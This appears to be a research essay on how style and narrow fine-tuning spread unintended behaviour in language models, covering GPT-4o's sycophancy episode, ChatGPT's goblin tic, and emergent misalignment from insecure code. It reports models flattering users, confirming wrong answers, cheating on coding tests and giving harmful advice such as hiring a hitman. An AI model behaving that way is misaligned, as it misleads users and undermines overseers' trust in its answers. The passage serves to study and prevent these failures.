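OpenAI investigated and publicly described two changes to ChatGPT's personality that went wrong. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the chatbot flatter its users. From November 2025, OpenAI noticed ChatGPT mentioning goblins in unrelated answers, and traced the habit to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The GPT-4o update is a poor test of whether training on a style has side effects, because it changed much more than style. The Nerdy case is a better test, because OpenAI had meant to reward only a manner of speaking.

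### What the GPT-4o update changed

According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, the company wanted ChatGPT's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. The resulting chatbot praised almost anything. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. OpenAI also found that the model encouraged users' doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse.

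A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists some of the changes involved, including fresher data, adjustments to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

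Several changes can do this together even if each is harmless alone. Suppose the support company trains its chatbot on w × quality + (1 − w) × approval, where w is the weight of the main reward, quality. A customer wrongly believes that the warranty covers water damage. A reply that corrects him scores 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for approval, while one that agrees with him scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. The correction gets the higher total as long as w is above 0.6. If w starts at 1 and three changes each lower it by 0.15, any one of them leaves it at 0.85, and the correction still scores higher. All three together lower it to 0.55, and the chatbot learns to agree.

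OpenAI hasn't published its real weights. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that the company trained a separate reward model to predict which button a user would press, and that this reward was the easiest to increase.

The update therefore trained the model on more than style. A reward for user approval favours agreement whatever the tone, so the sycophancy may not have been a side effect of friendliness. To find out whether the new tone contributed, OpenAI would have had to train a version with that tone but without the feedback reward, and its accounts don't mention one.

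The system prompt was at first suspected of causing the sycophancy, because it included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". Willison (2025), who compares the prompt before and after OpenAI's first fix, notes that the company later confirmed this line was not the cause. The revised prompt instructed the model to be warm yet honest and to avoid unfounded flattery. OpenAI evidently thought this could remove the sycophancy and keep the warmth, at least as a stopgap.

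### Why testing did not stop it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users. None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's stated approach.

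The company also gave candidate models to a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But one of the test's measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the new reward had trained the model to get good feedback. A model that had learned to flatter people for approval would therefore do well in the test as well as in training.

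The people who tried the model by hand came closest to catching the problem. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going, and discussed this as sycophancy. In OpenAI's account, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the company's hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone named the problem, but they agree that OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than these concerns.

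OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous model, which took about a day.

That model, called GG internally, was a poor baseline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing HH only with GG would have shown how much sycophancy the last update added, but not any that GG already had. The support company would have the same problem if it compared its friendly chatbot only with a predecessor that already agreed too readily.

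OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. If the scoring method used in training also produced these results, they may somewhat overstate the improvement, since the model would have learned to score well by that method.

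Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and that they had lost a friend. The two models differed in many ways, so the complaints don't show that reducing sycophancy also reduced warmth. Still, a company that trains against sycophancy has reason to check whether the model's tone has changed too.

### The Nerdy personality and the goblins

Users could choose a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who was passionate about truth and critical thinking and should use playful language to undercut pretension. OpenAI rewarded its models during training for following this prompt well.

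The first sign of trouble came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI responded by looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include those words. They found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

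With GPT-5.4 the habit grew, and a second investigation found it concentrated among users of the Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". From these shares one can work out how much more often Nerdy responses mentioned goblins than all others did:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

For example, if 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions, 200 would be in the 2,500 Nerdy responses (one per 12.5 responses) and 100 in the other 97,500 (one per 975). So a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as another response to contain a mention, assuming few responses contained more than one.

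People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games, which would put goblins in the answers without any fault in the training. OpenAI then isolated the cause better by using its coding assistant, Codex, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't, all written by the model for the same task during reinforcement learning. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, that share should have been about half. The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

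This explained the goblins in Nerdy answers but not in other answers, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. So the investigators tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

Goblin mentions can rise by the same proportion in Nerdy and other answers and still be far more common in Nerdy ones. Suppose they go from 2 to 8 per 100 Nerdy responses, and from 2 to 8 per 8,000 others. Both rates have quadrupled, but Nerdy responses still mention goblins 80 times as often. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If training raises the score of "goblin" by the same amount under every prompt, it multiplies the word's probability by about the same factor everywhere, as long as the word remains rare, which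 would produce this pattern. OpenAI doesn't report whether training had this effect.

OpenAI also describes a second route, through training data. The Nerdy reward makes goblins more common in the answers the model writes during training. Developers then reuse some of those answers for SFT, and the model, or its successor, learns the habit from them. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. The investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had no Nerdy setting at launch, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did.

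OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex that forbids talking about goblins and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports.

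There is good evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training, but OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward for comparison. The published figures also don't show how much of the effect came directly from the reward and how much came from the reused answers.

The case shows a verbal habit spreading, but OpenAI's post reports no measurement of whether Nerdy training also changed the models' honesty or willingness to refuse. Such changes would be harder to notice than mentions of goblins, which a text search can count, because no keyword identifies replies that agree with a customer who is wrong.

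### When a habit stays under its prompt

Shared weights explain how a reward given under one prompt can change the answers to others, but not why some habits spread and others don't. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions, also influences its behaviour under other prompts. Training under a prompt that brings out something close to this default changes the part shared across prompts, so the effects spread widely. Training under a prompt that brings out a very different character mostly changes behaviour under that prompt.

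To test the idea, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours under 15 different system prompts, making 120 models. They measured how narrowly each behaviour stayed in place by a subtraction:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The other prompts excluded any that explicitly asked for the behaviour. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers also measured each training prompt's distance from the default by comparing the model's average activations over 10,000 web texts with and without the prompt. Behaviours trained under more distant prompts stayed narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The relation was stronger for some behaviours than for others, so distance can help rank prompts by how far a habit will spread but can't predict the exact rate.

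One of the four behaviours deliberately copied OpenAI's problem. The researchers had a model answer ordinary questions under the opening line of the Nerdy prompt plus an instruction to always include "Goblin", and used the answers as training data. Models trained on this data under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins often under other prompts. Qwen mentioned them in 56% of answers under the training prompt and in 39% under others. When the training prompt was instead the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with a narrowness of 62 points.

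ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread beyond the setting in which they were trained, and a further experiment suggests a possible reason. The researchers trained a model on a behaviour without a system prompt, then trained it on the same behaviour under a specific prompt. The table compares this with training only under the specific prompt. "Elsewhere" is the average over other prompts, and the figures cover three specific prompts.

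| Behaviour | Specific prompt only: under it | Specific prompt only: elsewhere | Default first: under it | Default first: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 63.8% | 0.4% | 72.8% | 68.0% |
| Confirming wrong answers | 67.1% | 46.1% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| Cheating on coding tests | 78.0% | 27.0% | 76.8% | 71.0% |

After the first stage alone, goblins appeared in 46% of answers elsewhere. The second stage raised that rate by 22 points, to 68%, even though all its training took place under one specific prompt. When a model skipped the first stage, the same training had almost no effect on its answers outside that prompt.

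If OpenAI's reused answers taught its models to mention goblins without the Nerdy prompt, those answers could have acted as the first stage, and the effects of later Nerdy training would then have spread more easily. This is only a possible reading, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning on far larger models, while the goblin experiments used SFT on small ones and required a goblin in every answer.

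The second row matters more for side effects on honesty. Its training data were 1,000 conversations in which a user proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant praised the user and confirmed the answer. When the user proposed a wrong number in the test, the models confirmed it most of the time. They also did so in 46% of cases under other prompts, where goblins had almost vanished. Some of those mistakes may predate the training, since a small model can accept a wrong answer without such training. The data also taught the models to say yes every time, not just to use a certain tone. But a company would teach its chatbot much the same thing by fine-tuning it on cheerful replies to customers who happen to be right.

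The second behaviour spread more widely even when the first stage had taught a different one. After training on goblins without a system prompt, the narrowness of later sycophancy training under a specific prompt fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The goblin training had also moved the specific prompts' activations closer to the default. In another test, the researchers deliberately brought a prompt closer to the default by training the model to answer web texts with that prompt as it would without it. Behaviours later trained under that prompt also spread more.

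The researchers also found this difference in the model's activations. A chat model reads the system prompt first and, just before it answers, a marker that opens its turn and is the same under every prompt. The researchers replaced the trained model's activations at one of these places with those of the untrained model. Replacing them at the system prompt weakened the narrow habits most, while replacing them at the marker had the larger effect on habits that had spread.

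If a developer wants a habit to stay under its prompt, the model suggests protecting the default. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective:

loss = loss on the task + KL( p₀(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) )

Here p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the model in training, and both read the user's message x without the special prompt. The penalty is averaged over messages and keeps the model's ordinary answers as they were. When Qwen was trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut goblins under other prompts from 39% to 4.5% and slightly increased them under the training prompt.

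This would suit an optional personality like Nerdy, but not the support company, which wants its chatbot to be friendly without a prompt. The company therefore has to change the default behavior that the penalty protects. By the same theory, any side effect of such training should be widespread.

Even when a prompt is chosen purely as a trigger, the behaviour trained with it can appear under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice with an arbitrary session number as the system message. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions 57% of the time with the number and 49% of the time with other prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied bad behaviour to a special token and found that prompts resembling the training prompt could produce the behaviour without the token.

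### Habits tied to accidental cues

Models can also learn from context outside the system prompt. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that they attach behaviours to incidental features of the user's message. Developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each meant to teach something specific. A collection shows the model what to do but rarely when to stop doing it, so the model may treat whatever the collection's prompts have in common as a cue for the behaviour.

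Murray and colleagues traced many such cues in Tülu 3, a model with public training data. For example, the model sometimes writes code when a user asks an ordinary question in formal language. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in one collection of coding problems. The researchers' tool describes a faulty answer in a few short phrases, finds the training answers with the most similar descriptions, and counts the features their prompts have in common.

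Tülu 3 had a verbal tic that resembles the goblins, though it was easier to explain. The model often ended mathematics answers with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples linked this phrase to problems in two numbered parts, and 93% of the prompts in that format came with it. When the researchers retrained the model on the same problems with the phrase removed, the model never used it. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, its frequency changed with the proportions.

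A more serious case began as an attempt to reduce sycophancy. About 11,000 of Tülu 3's training prompts train it to push back against users, and about 250 of those are questions about when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject the premise of these questions, but then also rejected true premises in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

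The researchers varied the data to confirm the cause. False denials became rarer when they removed examples of rejected inventions or added questions about real ones with correct answers. Removing all the pushback examples also made false denials rarer, so different parts of the data had reinforced one another. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The support company could make the same mistake in the other direction if it trained its chatbot to firmly correct customers who misread their warranty but included no examples of customers who read it correctly.

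According to Murray and colleagues, a behaviour stays in its intended context if the training data include similar prompts that call for a different response, and spreads if its cue also occurs in ordinary messages. This suggests another possible explanation for the goblins: Nerdy training may have taught the model to mention them in response to playful or technical conversation as well as to the Nerdy prompt. If so, they should be concentrated in such conversations even without the prompt. If they came through the default persona, they should be spread more evenly across topics. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown by topic that could distinguish the two explanations, and both could be true.

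Later training doesn't reliably remove these associations. Tülu 3's developers released versions of the model from before and after preference training and reinforcement learning. Across these versions, some of the habits that Murray and colleagues measured grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally didn't disappear. They also appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

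Additional context weakens these side effects. Tülu 3 denied true inventions less often when other text came before the question, even if that text consisted of examples of the same denials. Anthropic's published system prompts also reduced but didn't eliminate the failures that the researchers found in Claude models. A company that tests its chatbot only with a long system prompt could therefore miss a habit that returns when the same model has a short one.

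## Insecure code and the persona explanation

A verbal tic like "goblin" does little harm when it spreads, but training on harmful answers can spread much worse behaviour. In February 2025, researchers reported that GPT-4o, after further training on insecure computer code, sometimes suggested hiring a hitman to users who complained about their husbands. They called this effect emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, describes the original experiments and later ones. The leading explanation is that the training brings out a different character in the model, which may also explain the side effects of training on a style.

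### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The training set had 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security hole. For example, when a user asked for a function to copy a file, the code copied it but also let everyone on the computer change the copy. The users hadn't asked for security holes, and the answers contained no comments or warnings. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks, which it had rarely done before.

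The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An LLM judge scored each answer for harm, and a similar judge removed incoherent answers. The original model never gave a misaligned answer, while the fine-tuned model did so 20% of the time. In one answer it told a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills, and in another it wrote that AIs should enslave humans.

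The rate depends heavily on the questions and the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the researchers had selected those eight questions, and that the rate was only 6% on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance. On the selected questions, it rose to about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and was lower for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The effect also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, including the base version, so post-training can't be the cause.

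### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues trained a control model on the same kind of coding tasks with secure answers, and it didn't become broadly misaligned. So neither the fine-tuning procedure nor the narrow subject was enough to cause the misalignment.

Another control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for code with security holes, for instance to teach a class about them. The broad misalignment then disappeared from the standard tests. A programmer who supplies flawed code for a class is helping, while one who silently puts the same flaw into a customer's program is doing harm. The researchers therefore suggest that the intent implied by the answers matters, not just their content.

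They also compared the insecure-code models with models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Those models complied with the requests but didn't show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, but gave harmful answers to innocent questions. A developer who tested only refusals could miss the problem, just as AdvBench didn't reveal the factual errors of most of the warm models.

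One later dataset came from context distillation. The researchers had GPT-4o continue number sequences under a system prompt telling it to be "evil and misaligned", then removed the prompt and trained another copy on the sequences. These contained no advice, but they often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The new copy gave misaligned answers, mostly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Models trained on numbers generated with no system prompt, or with one asking for a helpful assistant, showed almost no misalignment.

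Later work complicates the result of the control in which the insecure code was requested for teaching. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on this version and found that it gave misaligned answers when a test prompt contained cues from the training, such as a statement that the task was educational. The harmless purpose seems to have limited the effect to certain contexts rather than prevented it.

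Nadaf couldn't reproduce the contrast in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on unrequested insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the teaching version. A more sensitive measure showed a small difference in the expected direction. The first training step on the unrequested code raised the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, about 7% more than the first step on the teaching version did. So implied intent mattered a great deal in GPT-4o on ordinary questions, but it doesn't have the same effect in every model.

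### Finding a persona inside GPT-4o

If training on insecure code brings out a bad character in a model, there might be a trace of that character in the model's activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for this trace using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and many correspond to ideas that people can recognise.

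The team trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer while the model processed text like its original training data. They also fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 wrong answers in a field such as health, law or car maintenance. All the wrong-answer datasets produced broad misalignment, but correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

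The researchers then measured how much each of the 2.1 million features changed between the original model and the misaligned copies on 44 test questions. To test whether the 1,000 features that increased the most caused the behaviour, they "steered" the model with them, adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations as the model wrote. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment and read the passages that activated each one most to see what it represented.

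The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal boasting about his attacks, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies made them behave better. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because they show that the feature can cause the behaviour.

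Six of the ten features involved sarcasm, understatement or scathing criticism. This is relevant to style training because sarcasm is usually considered a style. A sarcastic writer may recommend something foolish and mean the opposite, and a model trained on such sentences could learn to give the foolish advice in earnest. Steering GPT-4o with one of the sarcasm features made it give more factually wrong answers, while steering with the toxic persona feature made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors. A company that wants a sarcastic chatbot therefore has a reason to check its answers for factual errors. However, training a model on answers that are sarcastic but correct may not have the same effect as steering it with a sarcasm feature.

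OpenAI researchers found a similar pattern in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, so the model had no bad examples to imitate. It became misaligned anyway, and in its written reasoning it sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable features in four open-weight models, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The paper also found that fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did, possibly because a question and answer shows how the assistant itself behaves, while a document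 shows what some author wrote.

### How lasting the repair is

The OpenAI team also reversed the misalignment with little data. They took the GPT-4o copy trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and the researchers considered even those borderline. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5%.

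This repair may be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could pass the standard test, but they gave misaligned answers again when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. Mixing good and bad data from the start had the same weakness. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% insecure code almost never gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it had to put them in a coding template.

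Answer length can also distort the results. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and the misalignment fell sharply within 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. This shows that a difference in style between two datasets can look like a difference in what they teach about safety. The study covered one model and mainly one subject, so it doesn't overturn OpenAI's finding.

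### The persona account as a hypothesis

Marks and colleagues offer the most general version of the character explanation. On the persona selection account, every later training example acts as evidence about which of the many characters a model can simulate is the assistant. Characters who would probably have given the answer in the example become more likely, and characters who probably wouldn't have given it become less likely. This amounts to Bayes' rule, which for two characters reads:

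odds after = odds before × p(answer | saboteur) / p(answer | careful helper)

Suppose that before training, the odds that the assistant is a saboteur rather than a careful helper are 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that a saboteur would leave a security hole in 50% of answers and a careful helper in 5%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds by 10, and after three of them the odds are even. If the user has asked for a security hole, however, both characters would include one almost every time. Each such answer then multiplies the odds by about 1, so even thousands of them hardly change the odds. The hypothesis thus explains the results of the teaching control in GPT-4o.

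The persona explanation also fits the finding that only some answers become misaligned, because insecure code is evidence for more than one character. Marks and colleagues list malicious, subversive and sarcastic programmers, and a careless programmer could also write such code. They don't claim that the assistant becomes a single character who acts the same way everywhere, and they are unsure how much of a model's behavior characters explain.

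Nadaf found evidence that such a character exists in the model before any harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B process identical answers twice, once after a system prompt describing a dangerously reckless speaker and once after one describing a careful speaker. The difference in activations gave him a small set of persona directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code. When he removed these directions throughout training on bad data, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

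An important weakness of this experiment is that removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. If it didn't learn to give the bad advice, one would hardly expect the advice to spread. The evidence therefore fits the persona account but doesn't show that one can block the persona while still teaching the narrow behaviour.

Nadaf also looked for directions that track style, such as formal or casual speech. About 82% of the persona directions lay outside them, but the 18% overlap is still more than a hundred times what chance would produce. Style and recklessness are therefore mostly separate in this model, so a style could affect a model's conduct a little but wouldn't necessarily do so.

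If the persona hypothesis is right, training a model on a narrow set of good behaviors should also improve its behavior more broadly, and there is some evidence that it does. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes a model that had been trained to be helpful but had no safety training. After fine-tuning on only two kinds of safety problem, harassment and illegal acts, the model also did better on kinds that the researchers had removed from the data. The size of the gain varied with the ethical principles behind the training.

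### Distance from the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that talk of an evil persona obscures a simpler explanation. On this account, misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts, as learning generally does, and one can predict where it will appear before training starts.

They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its activations to find the centre of the data. They then measured how far each of 822 ordinary user prompts was from that centre. After the harmful training, the model's answers were more harmful on prompts closer to the centre. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean harm always fell as distance grew. Before the training, there was almost no correlation.

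That figure overstates how accurate the prediction is for any single prompt. The researchers grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also reported the result from the model layer where it was best. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change the harm in the answers, but distance from the training data had almost no relation to that change. A direction fitted to earlier harm scores did predict part of it.

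Two other experiments are more direct evidence against a single evil character. In the first, the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code that returned similar advice, and rewrote insecure code as advice. The content was meant to stay the same, but changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. In the second, they extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. This raised the copy's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the copy's own direction lowered that rate to 1.3%.

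This seems to contradict Nadaf's finding that different subjects share the same persona directions. But Li and colleagues also found similar directions in models trained on different kinds of advice, so the disagreement is mainly about whether insecure code produces them too. Nadaf got his directions by describing different speakers to an untrained model, while Li and colleagues got theirs from models after harmful training, and mostly used larger models.

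Li and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with original models that were only prompted to act evil. The trained models became less harmful as prompts moved away from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75, while the prompted models averaged −0.08. The researchers take this as evidence that the training didn't give the models a general evil persona. However, the prompted models varied widely, from −0.66 in one to +0.69 in another.

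These results are compatible with Marks and colleagues' version of the persona explanation, in which the prompt also affects which character appears, and hard to reconcile with a model that turns evil everywhere. But their account is harder to refute, since a mixture of characters that changes with context could fit almost any pattern after the fact. The distance measure can be used to predict in advance where harmful answers are likely, but it doesn't explain why training on bad code should lead to answers about hitmen rather than just to bad code, or why asking for the insecure code should make a difference. The two accounts address partly different questions, and both could be right.

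### Predicting the spread from the rate in training

A developer may care less about why a trait spreads than about how far. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found in November 2026 that how often a model shows a trait on the subject of its training predicts how often it will show it on other subjects. The relation is:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

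Here p_in is the share of answers on the training subject that show the trait, such as unsafe answers to medical questions, and p_out is the share on another subject, such as home repairs. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. On this scale, the relation between the two shares is a straight line with intercept α and slope β, which the researchers estimate separately for each pair of subjects.

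Suppose that α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, and that a model gives unsafe answers to 80% of medical questions. Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84, so the right side is −0.5 + 0.6 × 0.84, or about 0. Since Φ(0) = 0.5, the model should give unsafe answers to about half the questions on home repairs. The table adds other rates, a flatter line, and a line on which the trait spreads fully. All the values are illustrative.

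| Rate on the training subject | Elsewhere if α = −0.5, β = 0.6 | Elsewhere if α = −0.5, β = 0.3 | Elsewhere if α = 0, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 23% | 20% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 95% | 69% | 50% | 95% |

The researchers trained five models to give either unsafe or sycophantic answers. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and came from four developers, and one had an unusual architecture. The researchers also varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. For each pair of subjects, the results from all the models lay close to one line. Changing the settings mostly moved a model along the line, so settings that reduced the trait's spread also reduced how well the model learned it. Neither LoRA nor weight decay, a common way of keeping weights small, changed the slope much.

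To test how well the fits would predict a new model's results, the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its results from the others. The predictions typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. The unsafe advice predictions were weaker because slopes differed between models. When trained on bad advice about extreme sports, one OLMo model had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer would do better to measure a few other subjects than to rely on a line fitted to someone else's models.

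The slope did change when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only part of the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 28 to 64 in these models, and the researchers updated only three consecutive ones. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a flatter line than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. When models were trained on medical advice and asked about home repairs, the slope was 0.37 for the last layers and 0.63 for the first. A model could thus learn to give bad medical advice reliably while giving less bad advice on other subjects.

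A flatter line reduces spread only when the model has learned the trait well. In the table, with the same intercept, a slope of 0.3 gives less spread than 0.6 at 80% or 95%, but slightly more at 20%. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore claim a reduction only at higher rates.

Sycophancy, by contrast, spread to other topics almost one for one, as the last column of the table shows. A model that agreed with 80% of mistaken users on legal questions would do about the same on finance or sports. Whether the researchers updated the first layers or the last made no real difference. A company whose chatbot had learned to agree with mistaken customers about warranties therefore couldn't count on this method to stop it from doing the same about repairs.

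The test may overstate how far sycophancy spreads from one subject to another. The published training examples open the same way, with a user who gives a name and then states a false belief. All the subjects come from one collection, so the test questions may well share this form. If so, a model could learn to agree with anything that follows "I believe that", and switching from law to finance would make little difference. Questions in which the user's mistake is less obvious would be a stricter test.

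### What applies to a change of style

The training content in these experiments was itself harmful, even in the sycophancy data. In one example, a user with high blood sugar believes he can lower his insulin dose without seeing a doctor, and the model agrees. In another, a user proposes sending all his company's confidential information to a competitor, and the model praises the idea. These answers teach the model to give dangerous advice as well as to be agreeable, so the near-perfect spread of sycophancy can't be attributed to the agreeable manner.

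Training on correct answers rewritten in a warm tone is closer to training on secure code, the control that didn't produce broad misalignment. Nothing in the insecure-code results suggests that this training would lead a support chatbot to recommend crimes. Some harmless but unusual data can also cause misalignment, but a friendly tone is neither harmful nor unusual.

The formula doesn't predict side effects of style either, because it uses the rate of a trait on one subject to predict the rate of the same trait on another. If the company enters the share of friendly answers about warranties, it gets the share of friendly answers about other things. To learn whether friendliness leads to sycophancy, the company has to measure both. A single score for misalignment could also miss the change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly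 in which behaviours have changed, and that one behaviour can shift a lot even when the overall rate is low.

The reasoning about implied character carries over, but only as a hypothesis. An honest friend and a flatterer could both write "Happy to help! Your warranty lasts two years", so that answer is weak evidence of which one the chatbot is. If a customer wrongly believes the warranty covers water damage, a flatterer is more likely to cheerfully agree, and an honest friend is more likely to kindly explain why it doesn't. By this reasoning, the company should look most closely at the training conversations in which a customer is wrong, even if there are only a few.

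Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and accommodation often go together in a model's pretraining text. If so, even flawless training answers might not remove the risk. None of the experiments with insecure code tested this.

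## Profanity and odd tastes: unusual style without harmful content

Three small studies from 2025 come closer than the insecure-code experiments to testing whether an unusual style alone changes a model's behavior. The studies trained models to swear, express odd tastes or bring up excrement, then asked them the same eight open-ended questions. All three are posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers share early results.

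### Encyclopedia answers with swearing

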